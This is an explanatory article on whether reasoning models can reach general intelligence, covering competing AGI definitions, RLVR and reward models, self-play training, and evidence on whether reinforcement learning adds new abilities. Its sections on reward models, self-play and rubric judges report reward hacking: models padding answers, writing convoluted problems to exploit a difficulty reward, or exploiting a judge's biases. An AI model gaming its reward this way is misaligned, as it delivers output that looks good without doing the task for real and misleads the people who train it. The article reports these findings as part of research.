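# Whether reasoning models can reach general intelligence: continual learning, transfer and novelty

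## What would it mean for a reasoning model to reach general intelligence?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones in 2024, and as of December 2026 the strongest systems from every leading AI company are reasoning models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an older and looser term for a machine whose abilities range as widely as a person's. Whether reasoning models can reach AGI is one of the main disputes in the field, and the two sides often start from different definitions of the term.

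OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Testers at ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests out of unfamiliar puzzles, were also impressed but declined to call it AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Brockman and the testers reached different judgments after seeing much the same model do much the same things.

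### How a reasoning model is made

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, a huge collection of numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences others. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every point. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next token more likely. The weights come to capture grammar and also a good deal of knowledge about the world, because predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook, for example, takes some knowledge of chemistry. Engineers call the result a base model.

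A base model continues text but isn't reliably helpful, so companies train it further before release. For instance, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that when a user tells a chatbot it did a good job, this doesn't change its weights.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the user's request, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. Written reasoning helps because it also goes into this window. The network does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more computation on a hard problem and build on its earlier steps,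 much as a person uses scratch paper.

An agent is a model that acts as well as answers. It needs a harness, the software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its actions. The harness shows the model a file or a screen, the model writes a command, and the harness runs it and adds the outcome to the context window. This repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. The harness also determines what is kept from one step to the next, which can matter as much as the model does. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning. Claims about what a model can or can't do are therefore nearly always about the model in a particular harness.

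### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning is the step that turns a language model into a reasoning model. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats it as a framework for making a sequence of decisions when the consequences arrive late. A chain of reasoning fits that description because it may run for hundreds of lines before the answer proves right or wrong.

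Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check to find out. In a common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, one round goes as follows. The model gets a problem with a known answer and writes several independent attempts at it. A program compares each final answer with the known one (or, for code, runs the tests) and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each attempt then receives an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it did than its group:

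advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Finally, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make every token in the attempts with a positive advantage more likely and every token in the others less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive advantages and six negative ones add up to zero. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so the method rewards a rare success more strongly than a common one.

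This kind of training is attractive because nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. But the signal applies to the whole attempt, so if a correct attempt contains an unnecessary detour, the update makes the detour more likely along with everything else.

Now suppose that all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so all eight advantages are zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight succeed, because every reward again equals the mean. If the model solves a problem one time in a hundred, a group of eight will contain no success about 92% of the time. With 64 attempts that falls to about 53%, but this takes eight times the compute. If the model never solves the problem, more attempts won't help. Engineers can get around this with easier problems or hints, but the basic method works only on problems the model already solves sometimes.

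### Three ways to define the goal

A small group of researchers began using the term AGI in the 1990s, when the field was struggling and serious talk of thinking machines could damage a person's reputation. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser traces how the term's meaning has changed since then and distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is, two qualities the term now tends to blend. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early chatbots were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considered that generality enough, and in 2023 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI had already arrived. Most current definitions require more than generality.

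One family of definitions focuses on learning. ARC Prize defines AGI as the capacity to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The idea comes from François Chollet, who argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, since enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce almost any amount of it. A good test therefore gives a system something new and measures how much experience the system needs to learn it. But efficiency can be measured in different ways, and a model can do very well by one measure and terribly by another. ARC Prize counts the actions a system takes inside a new game. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, would count the reading that came before, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first.

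A second group of definitions is based on a range of abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

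| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, but in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still showed only these two models. The pattern of scores is more useful than the totals. Both models scored zero on memory storage, which covers tasks such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week, without a reminder. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps but thought this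 one needed a breakthrough. They suspected that some of the lost reasoning points had more to do with visual perception than with reasoning, because top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text.

A sum may not be the right way to combine such scores. GPT-5 lost seven points on speed, which includes moving a mouse pointer quickly, and ten on its inability to retain anything it learns, but few people would call those defects comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) instead uses a family of averages that runs from the ordinary mean to versions in which one very weak ability greatly lowers the result. The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores, for example, is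 zero. GPT-5's score drops from 57% to about 24% when taken over the whole family.

The third definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and the autonomy to do the work without someone directing each action. Under this definition, it doesn't matter how the system learned its skills or whether it resembles human cognition. New principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

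One can at least try to measure economic value. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. Professionals judge whether the AI's result is as good as the freelancer's. The best system completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. A newer one reached 15.8% in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was at 41.3% on 10 November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Even a perfect score would fall short of the charter's definition. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained to represent a whole job, which has half-stated goals and depends on colleagues.

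### How one system can pass and fail

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, in the more generous of the two harnesses. By that measure, it learns new games more efficiently than people do. But the same model finished only 20.8% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, so by the economic definition it isn't close to general intelligence. The research group Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65% on average. After newer models came out, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six she tested met Epoch's standard for an employee.

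Astra has no official score on the ability profile, and a grader would first have to decide whether notes stored by the harness count as memory. Unless they count, a model with fixed weights can't score above 90%, however good it is at everything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, lists the treatment of memory among the choices that the ability-profile definition leaves to whoever applies it.

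The mismatch can also run the other way. A company could retrain its model every month on fresh data from thousands of workplaces. The model would learn nothing between updates, yet it might outperform people at most paid work. It would then meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and still score zero for long-term memory storage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, similarly says that models without continual learning could still transform the world. So an obstacle to AGI under one definition may be only an inconvenience under another, and this applies to all three of critics' most common objections.

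### The objections, and what would settle them

**People have to keep teaching reasoning models.** The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gave this objection its best-known form in June 2025, when he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Much of what makes a human worker valuable comes from months of small corrections on the job. A released model doesn't benefit from such corrections because its weights stay fixed, and engineers who train it on new material risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities. Every lasting improvement therefore requires people to gather data, design checks and run the training again, and there are too many jobs with too many local details for them to do this everywhere. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training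 data, work out what problem it faces and absorb the lesson without overwriting old ones. The essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing experiences from getting better because of them, and storage alone would not be enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might prove easier than it looks. Evidence can show how much of the teaching people still do, and whether a model that has worked somewhere for weeks does the job better than on its first day without an engineer's help.

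**Their skills don't carry over.** The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 1998 that the neural networks of the time failed on cases outside the range of their training examples. Chollet's point that enough training can produce skill without generality is similar. RLVR makes the concern more serious because it needs tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Mathematics and programming have plenty of these, but negotiation, diagnosis and running a team have few. If what a model learns from checkable tasks doesn't transfer to others, more training will make it superb at mathematics but leave it mediocre at most of what people do. Such a model wouldn't meet ARC Prize's definition of general intelligence. One test is to train a model on mathematics and code alone and measure whether it improves at anything else. Another is to give it unpublished tasks and compare how much practice it needs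 with how much a person needs.

**They can't produce new ideas.** This is the oldest of the three. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything and would do only what people knew how to order it to do. The modern version is based on how models are trained. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people have written. RLVR then makes some answers more likely, but only ones the model already produces occasionally, because an idea that never appears in any attempt can't be rewarded. On this account, training only lets the model recombine what people have already written. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI in the 1990s, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

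Human ideas also recombine older ones, and most well-educated adults never make a discovery. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system could score 100% without making one. But the objection that models only recombine existing ideas still matters a great deal to anyone who expects AI to do science. It can be tested by checking whether a system has produced a result that experts confirm, that no earlier text contains, and whose decisive step didn't come from a person. If one has, it also matters whether the system found a worthwhile question itself or was given one.

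## How much human teaching do reasoning models still need?

People supply a reasoning model with four things: the text it learns from in pretraining, the tasks it practises on, judgments of whether its answers are good, and the engineering behind each new round of training. Critics who say models depend on human teachers may mean any of these, and researchers have got much further in replacing some than others.

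RLVR replaces most human judging with a program that marks the answers, and it removes the need for worked solutions. But someone still has to choose the problems and supply the correct answers (or, for code, the tests). Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Absolute Zero* that reasoning models still practised on collections that experts had put together. RLVR also doesn't reduce the need for pretraining text or for engineers, who still decide which data to use, in what order to run the training stages and when to stop, even where AI writes much of the code.

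### Turning preferences into a reward

RLHF, in which annotators compare pairs of answers, is the older way to get judgments, and it suits qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness. Training needs far more judgments than people can give, so engineers use the annotators' choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The standard formula links the scores to the choices:

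P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and two points makes it 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Engineers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices that annotators made, then train the language model with the score as its reward.

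The reward model was trained on very few of the possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that as the language model learns, its answers move further from those in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Wherever it scores an answer too highly, training pushes the language model towards that answer. This is known as reward hacking. For example, if annotators mostly preferred the longer of two answers, the language model may learn to pad its answers.

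Fresh labels help, but they are expensive, and in specialised subjects they may not exist. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable answers become harder to get as models reach the level of human specialists. AI judges are cheaper, but Pan and colleagues report that these judges tend to favour their own answers and that the order of the answers can sway them.

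### The market in practice

A program that checks answers is harder to game than a reward model, but training with one requires tasks with checkable answers, and supplying those tasks has become an industry. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, such as ones that teach a model to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that billions of dollars were going to doctors, PhDs and other experts for questions, example answers and reasoning.

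Millidge compared this to the era of expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules. Companies paid experts to help write those rules, and now pay them for examples that a model learns to imitate. He thought that a system needing so much expert help still lacks the core learning ability an AGI must have, and he moved his forecast for AGI slightly later. The comparison isn't exact, because a rule covers only the cases it mentions while a network can generalise from its examples, though how far it does so is a separate question about transfer.

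Patel's example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel agreed that this was possible, but said it wasn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools, such as browsers and terminals, once and centrally. Some people told him that the labs only need to automate AI research, after which the automated researchers could work out how to learn from experience. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem.

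In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel says a domain has to be replayable as well as checkable, so that a model can attempt the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. He calls this being "grindable". Replayability matters because RLVR works by comparing many attempts at one problem.

Patel's evidence is computer use, meaning operating ordinary websites and applications. Models improved at this much more slowly than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. For a coding task, engineers can copy a software project a thousand times and have a thousand agents try to add the same missing feature. They can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Labs can build imitations of Gmail or Slack instead, but Patel says this takes a lot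 of labour. He also mentions that good visual material is scarcer in pretraining and that video fills up the context window, so the example doesn't show how much of the slower progress comes from the difficulty of replaying tasks.

The argument is stronger for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes, and the result may take months or years.

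One reply is that models will build the practice environments themselves. Patel expects this for computer use. He thinks models will improve a great deal once they can write faithful copies of applications, and that writing the copies will itself be good coding practice. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents into about as many questions, each with a marking scheme, without anyone having to annotate the individual criteria. This is good evidence that people don't have to write every exercise. It is much weaker evidence about elections, because a model that practised on simulated voters would learn what works on the simulation, which may not work on real voters.

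### Models that set their own problems

Some researchers have tried to do without human-written tasks altogether. Zhao and colleagues built a system in which one model both sets programming exercises and solves them. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. A filter throws out programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

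The model gets a reward of 1 if it solves an exercise and 0 if it doesn't. It also gets a reward for setting the exercise, equal to 1 minus its success rate on it, or 0 if its attempts all succeed or all fail. Setting an exercise that it solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75. This favours exercises that are hard but still possible, which are the ones the model can learn from through RLVR.

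The researchers started the process with one trivial program that returns its input unchanged. A small coding model with 7 billion weights raised its average score from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. However, a model from the Llama family gained only 3.2 points with this method, compared with 4.5 with a method that used curated problems.

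The "zero" in the title applies only to the reinforcement learning. The base models had already been trained on a huge amount of human text and code, and people chose the programming language, the types of exercise and the filter.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the Python check as well. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers agree:

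reward = 1 − 2 × |share that agree − ½|

The reward is 1 if five answers out of ten agree and 0.2 if nine agree, and a further penalty discourages repeated questions. A model with 4 billion weights gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning.

A model can learn from its own votes when it gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, because training then makes it give the right answer more consistently. But if five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and three give the right one, the wrong attempts each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +0.77, while the right ones get an advantage of about −1.29. The update makes the right answer less likely, and the next vote will probably favor the wrong answer more strongly.

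### Why the gains stop

He and colleagues compared several rewards of this kind, some based on votes and others on the model's confidence in its own output. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. They attribute this to sharpening, in which each method strengthens the preferences the model started with. Sharpening helps where the model's confidence correlates with correctness and hurts where it doesn't. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the model and much less on engineering choices.

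Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse, so the method is useful for adapting a model to a few problems at hand. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes that the size of the set matters because an update on one problem also shifts the model's answers to others, and with many problems these shifts can add up until the whole model collapses.

Writing new questions doesn't prevent the decline either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tested the model on 500 problems it hadn't trained on:

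| Round | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By the end, the model was less accurate and had fewer ways of solving a problem. Six methods showed the same rise, plateau and decline. The researchers could anticipate the peak by training a small language model on one round's questions and answers and measuring how well it predicted the next round's. When the new material was no harder to predict than the old, there was little left to learn. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a related problem in which self-made questions differ in wording but exercise the same few skills.

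In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for what keeps the process stable. Their model wrote Python programs and predicted their output, at first with about 14% accuracy. The researchers varied the rewards and switched on or off a filter that admitted programs to the training pool only if they ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy reached 67% to 71%, even when the reward for solving came only from agreement among the model's own answers. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward, including one that checked answers against Python's real output. The pool had filled with programs whose output depended on chance details, so the model could learn nothing useful from them even when its answers were checked against the real output.

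This is encouraging for anyone who wants to do without human labels, because the filter is a few lines of code. But it has to be strict. When it let through 20% of the bad programs, accuracy was still 65%, but at 40% it was 0.4%. The filter also relies on an interpreter to check whether each exercise is sound, and there is no equivalent for history essays. Even the strictly filtered runs eventually levelled off. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the model's proposals entered the pool, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

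Bailey, Wen and colleagues (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026) got further in formal mathematics, where the proof-checking language Lean verifies every step. They gave a model 3,323 theorems to prove. For each theorem it couldn't yet prove, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem. When the second copy was rewarded only for difficulty, it learned to exploit the reward, and over 80% of its problems had convoluted "either this or that" conclusions. So the researchers added a third copy, the Guide, which scores each problem for relevance and clarity.

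After 200 rounds, their model with 7 billion weights had solved more of the theorems than a model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each. The small model had practised on those theorems over 6.3 million generations, so this doesn't make it better at mathematics overall. But it shows that practice on self-made problems can keep improving a model for much longer than it did in the earlier systems. People were still involved. The target theorems came from an existing collection, and during a long test run the researchers read the generated problems and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they spotted a new flaw.

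The most common remedy for a plateau is new information from outside. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) recommend it, along with larger models and more computation, in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, outside data raised their best system's mathematics average by 2.1 points. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to search for information without any human-written questions and answers, and the agents match or beat strong systems that had them. An agent can learn new things from the documents it finds, but people wrote most of those documents, so the method still depends on human writing.

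### Marking schemes for answers that no program can check

Many subjects have no answer key, but a teacher can still list what a good answer should contain. Bhattarai and colleagues turn such a list, called a rubric, into a reward. Each criterion in the rubric is worth a number of points, and a second language model decides how many an answer earns. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose the rubric for a question about a measurement allots five points for the right conclusion, three for explaining the main source of error and two for correct terminology. An answer that earns five, one and zero points on these criteria gets a reward of 0.6.

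With pass-or-fail rewards, a model learns nothing when every attempt fails. Partial credit solves this problem because eight flawed answers will usually earn different numbers of points, so the model can still learn from the better ones. The judge can also check answers against the source passage, which the model in training doesn't see, so its grading relies less on vague preference.

The researchers used one model to write the questions and rubrics, a smaller one as judge, and a third, with 8 billion weights, as the student. The student earned 71.7% of the available points on questions it hadn't trained on, but the judge can make mistakes. If its errors on different criteria are independent, a score based on ten equally weighted criteria has a tenth of the error variance of a score based on one. More criteria won't reduce a consistent bias, such as overrating confident prose, and the student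 can learn to exploit that bias as it would with a reward model.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, train a model without a judge. The model writes out some reasoning, and the reward depends on how much more likely this makes the words of a reference answer. A plain average over the words worked poorly, because easy words dominated it and the model could score well with empty reasoning. Giving more weight to the hard words worked better. The method beat ordinary imitation of the answers, but someone still has to supply the 200,000 questions and reference answers, and a good essay may share few words with the reference.

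### A design for systems that direct their own learning

With all of these methods, engineers still decide what kind of learning happens when. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) consider this the basic defect. In their view, AI companies have "outsourced" learning to human experts, who collect the data, design the training and check the results. A child, by contrast, chooses what to pay attention to and when to switch between watching, trying and asking.

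They propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns by observation, as a language model does in pretraining, and System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. System M controls the other two, using signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to select which data to learn from and whether to explore, practise or replay memories. If System A kept failing to predict how a new toy moves, for example, System M could have System B play with the toy and send the results back to System A.

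A process modelled on evolution would find the rules inside System M, which would then stay fixed during a system's life. Each candidate would learn over a simulated lifetime, and the process would keep the designs that learned best. People would still build the simulated worlds and define success, but they would no longer design the training. The computation required is a serious obstacle, because each lifetime yields only one data point and the search might need millions.

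Dupoux and colleagues present this as a blueprint and report no experiment with a complete system. Separate pieces exist, including game-playing programs that use curiosity-based exploration and methods that choose tasks at the edge of a learner's ability, as R-Zero's Challenger does. Nobody has shown that the pieces would work together at scale. The three researchers think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away, but they offer no calculation to support this. A company willing to keep paying for human teaching may not need to wait for fully autonomous learning.

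## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

Models trained on the majority vote among their own answers improve for a while by strengthening preferences they already have, and then get worse. Rewarding verified correct answers (RLVR) is more reliable, but the model still learns only from its own attempts, so RLVR may only bring out abilities it gained in pretraining. If so, companies couldn't reach general intelligence just by adding reinforcement learning, because each model would be limited to what its base model can do. They would need better pretraining or a better teacher.

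### Counting successes over many attempts

Most of the evidence comes from one measurement. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Because p isn't known exactly, researchers collect n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random k of them include at least one success. This probability is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For example, two correct answers in eight attempts give a pass@4 of 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

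For example, a test might have two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 61% |

Training has quadrupled the chance of success on a single attempt (pass@1) but lowered the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256). The curves for the model before and after training cross at nine attempts. Performance on the second problem falls because about 85% of the groups of eight attempts at it contain no success to learn from. Each update from the first problem also changes the same weights, which may make the rare solution to the second problem even rarer.

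Many researchers interpret a crossing like this as evidence that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can do. If the base model eventually solves everything the trained model can solve, and more, then training has only made some solutions easier to reach and others harder, without adding any new ones.

### The evidence for a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and a Llama model with 8 billion, against versions of the same models trained with RLVR. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME, a hard American competition for secondary-school students. They also tested programming and problems with pictures. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models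 caught up and passed them on every mathematics benchmark, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

Longer training widened the base model's lead at 256 attempts per problem. On competition problems not used in training, 150 steps of RLVR raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% and barely changed its pass@256 (69.1% to 68.3%). Another 300 steps added only 3.2 points to pass@1 and took 4.4 points off pass@256. One trained model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved.

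A base model could also reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. They picked school word problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME, the base model did so for five of six clear cases. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and passing a full set of software tests by guessing is very hard.

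Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k, so the student's network could learn abilities that RLVR hadn't taught it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found a similar contrast when they trained one model in two ways on the same dataset. Imitating written solutions maintained or raised the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four.

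Newer work, including *Flat-RLVR* (2026), also reports base models overtaking their trained versions when given enough attempts, but this doesn't always happen. In *INFUSER* (2026), a trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 128 attempts on four mathematics benchmarks, though on a test of general reasoning the base model caught up at only four attempts.

### Which words carry the improvement

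In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with 4 billion weights to the same model after RLVR. The base model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on one attempt, and the trained model solved 19.3%. The researchers then built a hybrid that compares the next token to which each model gives the highest probability. If the two tokens match, the base model generates the next token as usual, with some randomness. If they differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's token.

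The two models' top choices differed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at only those positions raised the score to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the improvement from training.

All of the hybrid's answers began with "Alright", as the trained model's answers usually did. When the researchers made the base model start with that word and let it write the rest itself, it scored 13.2%, achieving 35% of the improvement. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that RLVR mainly changes how often a model uses openings it already had, and that the opening affects its success in mathematics. A plausible explanation is that some openings lead to careful step-by-step work and others to a quick answer.

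These results fit the view that training brings out old abilities, since the base model can write 96% of a good answer itself. But in an answer averaging 6,200 tokens, the other 4% is about 250 choices, each of which affects everything after it. Those choices could supply most of the mathematics. The hybrid's answers were also nearly twice as long as the base model's.

Zhang and colleagues also could not replace the tokens borrowed from the trained model with a simple trick. Using the base model's favourite token at the same positions added only 1.5 points to the effect of "Alright", while the trained model's choices added 5.2. A rule that inserted "Wait" after certain headings, to imitate how the trained model stops to check, cut the score to 4.5%. In the successful answers they examined, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Training had taught the model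 which change helps at which point, and the hybrid needed the trained model at every step to supply that information.

With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5%, the trained model 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model might be due to chance. A trained model's pass@256 can therefore understate the value of what it learned, because the trained model's choices solved more problems when the base model wrote the rest. Zhang and colleagues don't take these results as proof that training creates solutions the base model lacks.

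Nobody knows exactly what a base model learned from its pretraining text, which complicates all these experiments. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) avoided this problem in *Select and Improve* by inventing an arithmetic of eleven relabelled symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting value. They taught one copy of a small model to work forwards, another backwards, and a third to do both, and then ran RLVR on longer problems.

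The third copy, which had been choosing between the methods at random, quickly learned which one suited each problem and reached at least 95%. The other two levelled off at about 60% and 50%. Neither discovered the method it lacked, and both made almost no progress on the kind of problem that their one method handled badly. Reinforcement learning did make the known methods work on longer problems than the model had seen before, so it improved skills as well as selecting them. The runs lasted at most 1,000 steps on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and a much longer search might have gone further.

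### Longer training and harder problems

In ProRL, a 2025 project, NVIDIA researchers ran RLVR for much longer than usual, with several measures to keep the model's answers from becoming too alike, and reported that this expanded what the model could solve. Wu and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on ProRL, later used 3,404 questions to compare two ProRL models with the model they were trained from, allowing 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each of the others.

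The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. The researchers also tested a separate set of puzzles, with up to 16,384 attempts at each, and much of what looked like new ability on one attempt disappeared with more attempts. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, the first ProRL model scored 96% on one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. However, on three kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

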